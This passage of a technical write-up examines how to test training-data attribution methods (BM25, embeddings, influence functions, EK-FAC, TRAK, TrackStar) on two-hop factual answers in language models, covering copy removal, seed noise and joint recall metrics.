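| Interaction | 74 | 0 | −74 |

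The Shapley shares are 38 and 39 in every case. A genuine two-hop answer should look like the case where the model needs both documents. The case where either is enough would suggest that each document supplies the answer on its own, perhaps because the first-hop document also mentions Showing. Anyone who publishes the shares should therefore include the four accuracies.

### Removing every copy of a fact

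Each run has to leave out all paraphrases of a fact together, because removing a single one changes almost nothing. If fifty documents state each fact, removing one document for each leaves forty-nine, and the interaction between the two removed documents looks like zero even though the answer depends entirely on the two facts.

Heidari and colleagues give a formula for interchangeable documents. Let xᵢ be 1 if copy i of the first fact is in the training data, and yⱼ be 1 if copy j of the second fact is. A model that needs at least one copy of each fact answers correctly when

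[1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₅₀)] × [1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…(1 − y₅₀)]

equals 1. A single remaining copy keeps its bracket at 1, and the product falls to 0 only when every copy of one fact is gone. Multiplied out, the formula has a term that involves all hundred documents. It is an idealisation, because real models often need several wordings of a fact before they can use it, as Berglund and colleagues found. Accuracy would probably start to fall some time before the last copy went.

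Unequal numbers of copies can produce a misleading result. Suppose one document says Russ is married to Hay and fifty say Hay was born in Showing. Removing the marriage document nearly eliminates the model's ability to give the two-hop answer, but removing one birthplace document has no effect, so single removals would credit only the first-hop document. Shapley shares have nearly the same problem if each document counts separately. In a random order, the marriage document comes after at least one birthplace document 50 times out of 51, so it gets 98% of the credit and the fifty others share the remaining 2%.

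Treating all copies of a fact as one unit makes the shares equal again. But summing attribution scores over all copies favours facts with more copies, so the decoys need as many paraphrases as the premise documents have.

### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same documents can differ, because training starts from random parameter values and processes the documents in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that each training run is a draw from a distribution of possible models, and that a document's effect is the change in that distribution when the document is removed.

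An experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues shows how noisy retraining can be when a single example is removed. They trained a small network to predict a property of concrete, removed one of four training examples at a time, and retrained with 500 seeds for each. In individual runs, the predicted outcomes had almost no correlation with the actual ones. When they averaged the outcomes over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. They conclude that removing one example is a noisy but still valid test.

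A two-hop test should need far fewer seeds, because removing every copy of an essential fact has a large effect. If the outcome has standard deviation σ between seeds and each condition is averaged over R seeds, the estimated effect of a single removal has a standard error of σ√(2/R). The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 2σ/√R, and it needs twice as many seeds for the same precision. If σ is 1 for the loss on one question, sixteen seeds would give the interaction a standard error of 0.5, which is enough to distinguish the 2.48 above from zero. Measuring an interaction of 0.2 with a standard error half that size would take 400 seeds.

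Averaging over many questions reduces the noise less than it would if their errors were independent. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that all questions share the same training run, so their errors are correlated. If the second lookup never forms in one run, hundreds of questions fail together.

Vary and colleagues also measured how much of the variation comes from the seeds. They retrained models on random halves of their training data and divided the variance between seeds by the variance due to the choice of data. This ratio, λ, was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, and 0.39 and 0.19 for two fine-tuned language models, GPT-2 and BERT. Seed noise shrinks the correlation between a method's predictions and the retraining results towards zero, multiplying it by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where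 R is the number of seeds. With one seed, a perfect method would appear to have a correlation of 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five seeds, the correlations would be 0.77 and 0.96.

Vary and colleagues correct for most of this by estimating the variance due to the seeds, which takes only two seeds per training set, and subtracting it from the total. They matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Their figures for language models may be optimistic for the main test, because their GPT-2 always started from the same pretrained parameters, whereas the looped model starts from random ones. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee stable results, though. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports tests of methods for making a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters forget training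 data. With five training seeds, the results of some methods covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes.

Using the same seed for all four models probably cancels only part of the noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that even a small change in the size of the training set can shift the step at which the model sees each document, and training can then produce a quite different model. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, and any effect that a seed has equally on all four models cancels in the differences. The experimenter should also keep the number of training steps the same and still average over seeds.

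An average can hide a split between runs. A mean accuracy of 40% might come from models that all score 40%, or from half of them scoring 80% and the other half almost nothing. In the second case, the low-scoring runs never learned to combine facts, so they can't be used to measure which documents matter when a model does. The intact chains in each rotated model help identify these runs. Ten seeds, or forty training runs in all, is a reasonable start, with more if the standard error exceeds about a quarter of the interaction.

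### Which effect a score estimates

Even with perfect measurements, an attribution method may disagree with retraining because it estimates something else. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, say that an influence is well defined only given a choice of the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the process that turns that change into a new model. They distinguish a mismatch in these choices from approximation error, which is inaccuracy in estimating the chosen quantity.

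To test this, they used a simple image classifier, for which they could compute each quantity almost exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. The ranking by one extra training step had almost no correlation with the ranking by the influence-function formula, which estimates where training would settle after a tiny change in an example's weight. The order also depended on whether they measured the loss or the raw output. This classifier is much simpler than a language model, but there is no obvious reason why these choices would matter less in a larger model.

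The four runs measure the effect of leaving a fact out of training entirely, while influence functions estimate the effect of giving it slightly less weight. Under the invented accuracy formula, the two agree if z₁ and z₂ can take fractional values. With both documents present, accuracy changes at a rate of 75 points per unit of z₁ and 76 points per unit of z₂, so a perfect influence function would rank both documents highly. The interaction therefore doesn't prevent a method from finding both documents one at a time. But in practice, a model may learn a fact just as well when its document has 90% of the usual weight. The rate of change would then be close to zero, even though the model needs the document to answer correctly.

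Another kind of score estimates the effect of leaving a document out of a single training step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used that effect as their ground truth in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and found that existing methods assume a simpler update rule than AdamW, the one developers normally use. When they accounted for AdamW, the rank correlation with actual retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at the lowest.

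This is a good reason to match the update rule in a two-hop test, but it is weaker evidence that such a method would predict the four runs. If the model trains on "Russ is married to Hay" ten times, skipping it once leaves nine chances to learn it, much like removing one of ten paraphrases. Deng and colleagues also found that the estimates were generally less accurate for steps further from the end of training, so a fact the model learned early may be especially hard to score.

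### Measuring recovery of the pair

Once retraining has confirmed which chains depend on both documents, each attribution method ranks the training documents for each correctly answered question. The simplest measure is recall at k, calculated separately for the first-hop and second-hop documents as the share of questions for which that document is among the k highest-ranked. The separate scores show which of the two documents a method tends to miss.

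The main measure should be joint recall at k, the share of questions for which both documents are among the top k. Averaging recall over the two hops can greatly overstate how often a method finds both. Suppose a method finds the second-hop document for 90 of 100 questions and the first-hop document for 30. Its mean recall is 60%, but its joint recall is only between 20% and 30%. It can't have found both documents for more than 30 questions, and it found both for only 20 if the 10 questions without the second-hop document are all among those 30. A method that found each document for the same 60 questions would also have a mean recall of 60%, but its joint recall would be 60% too.

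Mean reciprocal rank, the measure used in the single-fact experiments, is even less suitable because it ignores every correct document after the first. A method that always ranked the second-hop document first would score a perfect 1, even if it always ranked the first-hop document 5,000th.

The choice of k matters because of the decoys. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 20 single facts begin with the subject and about 20 end with the answer, including the premise documents. A method that only matched names might rank these 40 documents first, in random order. Its joint recall would then be 100% at k = 40 but about 6% at k = 10. It would be best to report joint recall at k = 2, where the premise documents must outrank everything else, and at k = 10, along with this name-matching baseline.

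Scoring each question by the worse of the two documents' ranks avoids having to choose a k. If the second-hop document ranks 1st and the first-hop document ranks 37th, the worse rank is 37, and an investigator reading down the list would need to read 37 documents to have both. Joint recall at k is the share of questions whose worse rank is k or better. The median over questions is safer than the mean, which a few ranks in the tens of thousands would dominate.

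The margin over decoys shows how far the premise documents score above or below the decoys, which ranks don't show. It is the lower of the two premise documents' scores minus the highest decoy score, divided by the standard deviation of all scores so that methods with different units are comparable. A positive margin means that both premise documents scored higher than every decoy. A positive margin smaller than its variation between seeds is weak evidence, since another training run might reverse it.

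### What the linear datamodeling score can miss

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score, which researchers commonly use to test attribution methods. They draw random subsets of the training documents, each often containing half of them, and train a model on each subset. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the documents in it. They then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the trained models' outputs. Park and colleagues chose sums because almost all attribution methods treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importance.

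For the three invented cases in the table, scores of 38 and 39 give sums of 77 with both documents, 38 with the first-hop documents, 39 with the second-hop documents and 0 with neither. The actual accuracies are in the same order as these sums in all three cases, so the rank correlation is always 1, although the interaction is 74, 0 or −74. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't show when the summed scores are far from the actual accuracies.

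A method can also miss the first-hop document and still score well. If it gives the first-hop documents 0 and the second-hop documents 39, its correlation when the model needs both is 0.89. Part of that correlation comes from the small differences between accuracies of 3%, 4% and 5%, which noise would probably blur. If those three accuracies were equal, the correlation would fall to 0.58, but even the correct Shapley shares, which would then also be equal, would reach only 0.82. A middling score could therefore come from a good method on a strongly interacting pair or from a method that found only half of the pair.

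These calculations cover only the two facts. A real test also scores thousands of other documents, so a method that handles those correctly could get a good result despite failing on the pair. Random subsets are also a poor way to remove a fact that has paraphrases. The chance that a random half of the documents omits all fifty copies of a fact is about one in 10¹⁵, so the experiment would almost never show what happens without it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) makes a similar objection for image generators, which can reproduce a concept from the few examples that remain after a removal. Drawing whole facts instead of single documents would fix this, but another likely problem would remain, because a model trained on half of the composed examples may never learn to combine facts.

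Heidari and colleagues measured how much an additive formula misses when facts depend on each other. They trained a separate transformer on each of many subsets of 24 groups of documents. The task was to chain several additions, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several groups taught the same addition. An additive formula fitted to 1,024 subsets had a normalised squared error of 0.669 on new subsets, where 0 would be perfect, compared with 0.071 for their best formula with interactions. The formula with interactions also roughly halved the error in predicting what happens when all groups that teach one addition are missing. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual associations, where the additive formula explained 58% of the variation between subsets and a single model with interactions explained 67%.

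*LoRIF* (2026) provides some evidence for the linear datamodeling score. It reports that the score agrees closely with the gain from one further training step on the highest-ranked documents, for every method tested except one based on similarity of representations. This suggests that a method that scores documents well overall usually ranks influential ones at the top. The evidence doesn't cover pairs, because neither test measures whether two particular documents appear together.

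A more direct check is to compare a method's predicted effect of removing both documents with the effect measured from the four runs. In the invented example, a method that predicted both single removals perfectly would give the documents scores of 75 and 76, and adding them would predict a joint loss of 151 points instead of 77. Halving the scores would make the joint prediction about right but both single predictions wrong, so a method needs to estimate the interaction to get all three right.

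## Ranking documents by text similarity

The least compute-intensive way to look for the premise documents is to compare their words with those of the question and answer, without using the model. For a two-hop answer, the result depends heavily on whether the query includes the answer and on how rare the names are.

### BM25 on five documents

BM25 gives a document points for each query word it contains. Rare words earn more points than common ones, repeating a word earns less each time, and long documents lose points because they contain more words by chance. *BM25S* (2024) notes that the method needs no training. It also implements five variants of the formula, so an experimenter should report which one they used. A common version is

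score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the words q in the query Q. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length in words, and L is the average length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeats stop counting, and b controls the length penalty. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives 1.5 and 0.75 as typical values, and Yu and colleagues used the same ones. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) gives the form used in the search library Lucene:

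IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Here N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain q.

Suppose the corpus contains the two premise documents and the three decoys in the table below. Four documents have five words and one has eight, so the average length is 5.6 words. The query is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and the search ignores capitalization, punctuation and possessive endings, so "Russ's" matches "Russ".

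The first-hop document shares only the word "Russ" with this question. Two of the five documents contain that word, so its IDF is ln(1 + 3.5/2.5) = 0.875. The rest of the formula is 1.05 for a word that occurs once in a five-word document, so the score is 0.875 × 1.05 = 0.92. The second-hop document shares "was", "born" and "in". Each occurs in three documents and has an IDF of 0.539, so the score is 3 × 0.539 × 1.05 = 1.70. Adding the answer to the query raises the second-hop document's score by 0.92, because it contains "Showing", and doesn't change the first-hop document's score.

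| Document | Words shared with the question | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ is married to Hay. | Russ | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hay was born in Showing. | was, born, in | 1.70 | 2.62 |
| Pim was born in Showing. | was, born, in | 1.70 | 2.62 |
| Russ is allergic to walnuts. | Russ | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| In which city was Orla's dentist born? Tindle. | in, which, city, was, born | 3.68 | 3.68 |

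The format decoy ranks first for both queries. Each premise document ties with one of the other decoys, and changing k₁ or b would not break the ties, because neither query contains the words that distinguish Hay from Pim or a marriage from an allergy. The ranking also depends on how the experimenter words the documents. If the first-hop document read "Russ's spouse is Hay", it would share "spouse" with the question and rank above the allergy document.

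When the query is the question alone, another document would rank even higher than the premise documents. "Russ was born in Kestrel" is irrelevant to the question about his spouse's birthplace, but it shares both his name and the words "was born in" with the question. Any corpus with several facts about each person is likely to contain a sentence like this.

Implementation details can also change the result. Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, split their text at spaces, so "Russ's" and "Russ" are different words and the first-hop document shares no words with the question. *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) gives an older IDF formula that lacks the added 1 and is negative for any word found in more than half of the documents. With that formula, "born" would lower the second-hop document's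 score in the five-document corpus. This problem is rare for content words in a large, varied corpus, but it might occur in one built from a few sentence templates.

### How the names decide the result

Including the answer in the query is fair because attribution starts from an answer the model has already given. Influence functions also use that answer, since they take the gradient of its loss, and Akyürek and colleagues combine the prompt and answer in their BM25 query. But for a two-hop question, including the answer directly helps find only one of the two documents, and how much it helps depends on how many other documents contain the same name.

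The effect also appears in a larger invented corpus of 10,000 documents of equal length, 2,000 of which say where someone was born. The words "was", "born" and "in" occur only in those 2,000, and no document gives Russ's birthplace. In the first case below, Russ and Showing each appear in one document. In the second, each appears in 20, and all the documents that mention Showing say where someone was born. In the third, Russ appears in one document and the answer is a country that 500 documents mention, 100 of them as a birthplace. A range means that the document ties with all the others in that range.

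| Names | Query | Rank of first-hop document | Rank of second-hop document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unique | Question only | 1 | 2–2,001 |
| Both unique | Question and answer | 2 | 1 |
| Both in 20 documents | Question only | 1–20 | 21–2,020 |
| Both in 20 documents | Question and answer | 21–40 | 1–20 |
| Unique subject, country as answer | Question only | 1 | 2–2,001 |
| Unique subject, country as answer | Question and answer | 1 | 2–101 |

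When names are unique and the query includes the answer, BM25 achieves perfect joint recall at 2, although it has no information about Hay. When each name has 20 documents, joint recall at 10 falls to zero because the documents about Showing fill the first 20 places. When the answer is a country, the first-hop document still ranks first, but the second-hop document has a 9% chance of being in the top 10.

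The symbolic data of Zhang and colleagues is closest to the middle case. BM25 would probably perform much better with names that occur nowhere else, while an experimenter who used real countries might conclude that it cannot find second-hop documents. It would be best to run the test with both unique and shared names and report BM25 results with and without the answer.

Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for BM25's strong results on their single-fact questions. In one task, they trained a model on invented functions, each of which has a new token as its name and always returns the same value. The distractors ended in the correct answer but named a different function. BM25 still did well because the token for the right function singled out the right documents. In a two-hop question, the word that would single out "Hay was born in Showing" is "Hay", which appears in neither the question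 nor the answer.

### Matching meaning instead of words

Embedding retrieval can match texts that share no words. It ranks documents by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the query's embedding, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. An embedding model has probably learned that "spouse" and "married" are related, so it could rank "Russ is married to Hay" above "Russ is allergic to walnuts", which BM25 could not do. It could also help when a name has several forms, because an exact word match can miss the alternatives. In the dataset of Akyürek and colleagues, subjects and objects each have 1.32 forms on average.

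Embeddings seem less likely to help with the second hop, because nothing in a query about Russ's spouse and Showing makes Hay a better match than Pim. Invented names may also add noise, since an embedding model might place "Hay" near farming and "Showing" near exhibitions.

Representation similarity makes the same kind of comparison using vectors from inside the model under study. Unlike BM25, it can rank documents differently for two models that gave the same answer, but it does not estimate any effect of training. Akyürek and colleagues averaged the vectors at all positions in a text and compared layers. They got the best results from the embedding layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context. They concluded that much of the method's effectiveness comes from similarity between words, which BM25 also measures, though differently.

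Yu and colleagues instead compared the final-layer vectors at the last position of each text, which worked poorly in all their settings. One plausible reason is that those vectors mainly encode the model's prediction of what comes next, which is "Showing" after the composed question but could be the start of almost anything after a finished document.

A middle layer might be more useful for a two-hop question. If the model represents Hay internally while it reads "Russ's spouse", that vector could resemble the one at "Hay" in each premise document. A single search would then find both documents, even though the question never names her. This is conjecture, and Johnston and colleagues found no clear sign of the bridge entity when they looked for it inside their small models. Even if the search worked, it would also retrieve "Hay plays the cello", so it would need to take into account the relation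 in the question.

### Searching twice

Question-answering researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which a system must find two documents and read the answer from them. *Simple yet Effective Bridge Reasoning for Open-Domain Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question that asks which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The question has enough detail to find the page about the film. But the answer is on the page about Shirley Temple, whom the question doesn't name, and concerns a part of her life unrelated to acting. The standard search for their dataset, HotpotQA, never ranked her page among its top results.

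HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, each written to need two Wikipedia introductions. In *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019) searched 5.2 million introductions with a BM25-based search engine, using only the question as the query. The easier of the two documents was in the top ten for 87.85% of questions, and the harder one for only 36.91%. The second figure is effectively joint recall at 10. It falls to 27.88% without comparison questions, which name both subjects, such as "Are Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas both Opera composers?"

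Iterative retrieval deals with the missing name by searching again. Qi and colleagues' system first searches with a phrase from the question and retrieves five documents. It then searches with a phrase selected from the question and those documents, ideally the bridge entity, and retrieves five more. The system found both documents for 61.01% of all questions and 53.23% of non-comparison questions. Xiong and colleagues predicted the bridge entity from links in the first set of pages. This raised the share of bridge questions with the answer page among ten candidates from 48.4% to 76.6%.

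In the five-document corpus, a search for "Russ" returns the marriage document and the allergy document with equal scores. A person or another model reading both can tell that only the marriage document names a spouse. A second search, for "Hay born Showing", gives "Hay was born in Showing" a score of 2.41 and "Pim was born in Showing" a score of 1.49. The tie between Hay and Pim disappears because the second query includes the bridge entity, Hay.

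The second search can succeed only if the first one finds the right document and the reader picks the right name. Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, write the chance of finding both documents as P(c₁ | q) × P(c₂ | q, c₁), where q is the question and c₁ and c₂ are the documents. When Qi and colleagues tested their two steps separately, the first found its document 85.86% of the time and the second 64.83%. Multiplying these gives about 56%, below the full system's 61.01%, and they attribute the difference to queries that sometimes retrieve both documents at once. Names that many pages share, such as that of the television series "House Rules", remained a problem. Samadi and Rafiei give the album "Red" as a similar example.

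These figures come from searches without the answer, so they may understate how well retrieval works for attribution. Natural questions also vary in how they connect to the documents. Samadi and Rafiei looked for rare words shared by the question and the two documents in HotpotQA's training set. In about 20% of questions, the second document was reachable only through the first. In 63%, the question shared rare words with both documents, and the documents shared rare words with each other. The question about Russ belongs with the 20%, but adding a rare answer such as "Showing" to the query also links it directly to the second document.

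An investigator who knows the answer can therefore collect the documents that mention Russ and those that mention Showing, then look for a name that appears in both sets. In the small corpus, Hay is the only such name. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 20 single facts about the subject and 20 about the answer make 400 pairs. With 2,000 entities, about 0.2 false pairs per question would share a name by chance. By this rough calculation, the true bridge entity would be the only candidate for about four questions in five, and the relations in the question would usually identify it in the rest. A purely textual search could have very high joint recall, so any gradient method in the main test should be compared with it as well as with a single BM25 search.

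Joint recall is also a better measure here than answer quality, because a retrieval system could miss most first-hop documents and still supply enough for a model to answer almost as well. In a preliminary experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave a question-answering model either both supporting passages or only the one with the answer. Its answers scored 66.07 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer when it had both passages, and 64.77 when it had one.

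### A valid chain that the model may not have used

However, a chain of documents can support an answer without having caused it. Iterative retrieval is designed to find connected documents, so it would return the same two if the model had guessed "Showing" or had learned Hay's birthplace from the question about Tam's sister.

Retrieval only has to propose candidates, which the experimenter can then test by retraining the model without them. This makes the search much more useful, because a few candidates are far easier to test than a whole corpus. But retraining doesn't reveal documents that the search missed. For example, a search for Hay's name would miss a document that says "In which city was Tam's sister born? Showing." because it doesn't mention her. If the model still answers "Showing" after retraining without either premise document, the experimenter knows that the chain was not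 essential, but has to look elsewhere for the documents that were essential.

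## Ranking documents by influence functions and TRAK

Unlike a text search, a gradient-based method can credit a document that shares no words with the question. It could in principle find both premise documents, and also the question about Tam's sister if the model learned Hay's birthplace from that. But there are several reasons to suspect that it would often miss the first-hop document in a real network, and nobody seems to have tested such methods on two-hop answers.

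### Deriving the influence score

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss J(θ) over N documents. If one document d then counts slightly more, by an extra weight ε, the best parameters move. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(d, θ) = 0

where L(d, θ) is the loss on the document. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

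H × dθ/dε + ∇L(d, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(d, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Let q be the composed question with its answer. By the chain rule, the loss on q changes at the rate −∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(d). Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that a negative rate means the document is helpful, because giving it more weight lowers the loss. Dropping the minus sign puts helpful documents at the top of the ranking:

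score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Increasing a document's weight by 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy, and decreasing it by 1/N is equivalent to removing the document. The formula is linear in the added weight ε, so it predicts equal and opposite effects. That can't be right when only one document contains an essential fact, because adding a second copy would change far less than removing the only one. The score may still rank documents correctly if it is wrong by a similar factor for all of them.

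The inverse Hessian can change the ranking greatly. If the answer has a gradient of 1 on each of two parameters, with curvatures 10 and 0.5, a document with a gradient of 1 on only the first parameter scores 0.1, while a document with the same gradient on only the second scores 2. Curvature tends to be high where many training documents constrain the same parameter. In a corpus with thousands of birthplaces, the correction should therefore reduce the credit for teaching the model to name a city after "was born in" more than the credit for linking Hay to Showing.

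The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy of replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. Adding the damping term λI, where λ is a small positive number, therefore guarantees an inverse.

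This remedy also turns the score into an estimate of the effect of training a little more on d while holding the model close to its current parameters and outputs. For this reason, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the method probably misses events such as the formation of a complex circuit during training. In a two-hop test, the composed examples from other chains teach the model to look up one fact after another, but they may get low scores even if the model could never have answered without them. This problem should affect the premise documents less, since they supply facts to a mechanism that already exists.

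Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also give a more general reason for doubt. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters does not necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour. Using a small model trained from scratch makes a more accurate inverse and longer training practical, which can reduce the first two problems but not the third.

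### EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar each replace it with a smaller approximation.

EK-FAC, the method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, treats each layer separately. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input, x, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, g. EK-FAC assumes that x and g vary independently, so that two small matrices can describe the layer's curvature:

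G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of xxᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block of G would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S have about 17 million each. EK-FAC then finds the principal directions of A and S, and measures the average squared gradient along each combination of them. These measured values, Λ, replace the ones that the independence assumption would imply:

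G ≈ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S) Λ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ

Q_A and Q_S hold the principal directions. To invert G + λI, EK-FAC only needs to add λ to each value in Λ and take the reciprocal. To score a document, it multiplies the query's gradient by this inverse and by the document's gradient in each layer, then sums the results over layers.

Treating layers separately ignores any curvature between them. If the model stores Russ's marriage in an early layer and Hay's birthplace in a late one, the curvature correction treats the two as unrelated. Both documents can still receive influence scores, because the gradient of the answer's loss reaches both layers. The original experiments also covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each word position separately, and not the attention layers, which move information between positions. The scores would therefore exclude any change a premise document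 made to the attention layers.

TRAK begins by choosing a different quantity to differentiate. Instead of the loss it uses the log-odds of the correct token, f = log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the token's probability. Park and colleagues then treat f as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. The network becomes a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of removing one example. The inputs to this regression are gradients, which are as long as the model has parameters, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix P to shorten it:

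φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z)

score(d, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(d) × (1 − p_d)

Φ is the matrix of all the documents' shortened gradients, and p_d is the probability the model assigns to the correct output on document d. The term (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ has the same role as the inverse Hessian.

TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the documents, and applies soft thresholding, which shrinks every score and sets small ones to zero. Park and colleagues justify the thresholding by noting that a prediction usually depends on only a few examples. Thresholding is risky for a two-hop answer because a first-hop document with a modest score could end up tied at zero with most of the corpus. Ranking documents by their unthresholded scores would be safer.

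TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, differentiates the loss and adds two further corrections:

g(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z) / √V]

score(d, q) = g(d) · g(q) / (|g(d)| × |g(q)|)

V is a running estimate of each parameter's squared gradient, which many training algorithms already keep. Dividing by its square root prevents a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. R is a curvature matrix that mixes gradients from training documents with gradients from the test questions. It gives less weight to directions common to all the test questions, so a document gets little credit for matching the question's template. This should lower the ranking of format decoys such as the question about Orla's dentist. The last line divides each vector by its length, so a document can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

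| | EK-FAC | TRAK | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity differentiated | Loss | Log-odds, then a factor of 1 − p_d | Loss |
| Random projection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Curvature | Two small matrices per layer | One matrix of projected gradients | Per parameter, then per block of layers |
| Equal-length gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Parameters included | MLP layers | All | All except token embeddings |

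Random projection saves a lot of storage but adds noise. After projection to k dimensions, two unrelated gradients have a cosine similarity of roughly ±1/√k instead of zero, or about 0.016 for k = 4,000 and 0.004 for k = 65,536. Among 40,000 documents, the highest similarity for an unrelated document would be about four times as large, at 0.06 and 0.016 respectively. By this rough calculation, a first-hop document with a true similarity of 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from unrelated documents at k = 4,000 but would score clearly above them at k = 65,536.

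Chang and colleagues projected gradients to 65,536 dimensions, and their results for an 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that size. They suspect this is because facts about many different entities are hard to compress. They didn't use more dimensions because the stored gradients for 365 million documents already took up 87 terabytes. An experimenter with 40,000 short documents can keep far more dimensions, or skip the projection if the model is small enough.

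*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes filtering candidates by word overlap before computing their gradients. This saves time but can also reintroduce the weaknesses of text search. In a two-hop test, the filter could discard the first-hop document before the influence function scores it. The test corpora are small enough to score in full, so the filter is unnecessary.

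### A model with two parameters

The simplest model of a two-hop answer has one number for each fact. Let a be how strongly the model has learned that Russ is married to Hay, and b how strongly it has learned that Hay was born in Showing. Each runs from 0 to 1. The model's score for the answer "Showing" is

f = a × b

so it is high only if the model has learned both facts. Suppose that extra weight on the first-hop document raises a at a rate of 1 and has no effect on b, while extra weight on the second-hop document does the reverse. The first-order score of each document is the rate at which f changes, which is b for the first-hop document and a for the second-hop document.

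| Point in training | a | b | First-hop document's score | Second-hop document's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the marriage learned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the birthplace learned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both facts learned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the end of training, both documents get the maximum score, while "Pim was born in Showing" gets zero because it changes neither a nor b. A perfect first-order method would therefore have 100% joint recall at 2. Dependence on both facts does not by itself prevent the method from finding either document. The two scores add up to 2, although the answer's score can fall by only 1. Correcting this requires a second-order term but does not affect the ranking.

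Before the model has learned either fact, neither document gets any credit, because strengthening one fact is useless without the other. When the model has learned only one fact, the document containing the other scores well. The checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from which the experimenter takes gradients, can therefore determine which documents appear to matter. Park and colleagues found that TRAK lost little accuracy on their tasks when they used models that had not finished training. For two-hop questions, however, an unfinished model might have learned only one of the facts, so an experimenter should confirm that a checkpoint answers the composed questions before using it.

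Methods that add up scores over training have a different problem. They can give more credit to the document whose fact the network learned later, even when the answer depends equally on both. TracIn, which Yu and colleagues tested, compares the gradients of document and query at several checkpoints and weights each comparison by the amount of training it represents. In the two-parameter model, suppose the network learns the birthplace first. While b rises from 0 to 1, a is 0 and f doesn't change, so the second-hop document gets no credit. When a rises afterwards, f goes from 0 to 1 and the first-hop document gets all the credit. If the network learned the facts in the other order, the second-hop document would get all the credit. If a and b rose together, each document would get half, which is also its Shapley value.

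In the control run, the network can't combine the two facts, so in the model f depends on neither a nor b. Both documents should therefore get scores close to zero, apart from any effect of what they teach the network about the word "Showing" in general.

### Why the first-hop document may score lower

In the two-parameter model, training on each document directly changes the number used to compute the answer. A real network is instead trained to predict each document's own words, and only the second-hop document ends in the answer to the composed question. The first-hop document trains the network to output "Hay".

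The structure of the gradients makes this difference more precise. As each token's gradient in a layer is the product of an input vector x and an output vector g, the similarity of two such gradients, before any correction for curvature, is

(x_q · x_d) × (g_q · g_d)

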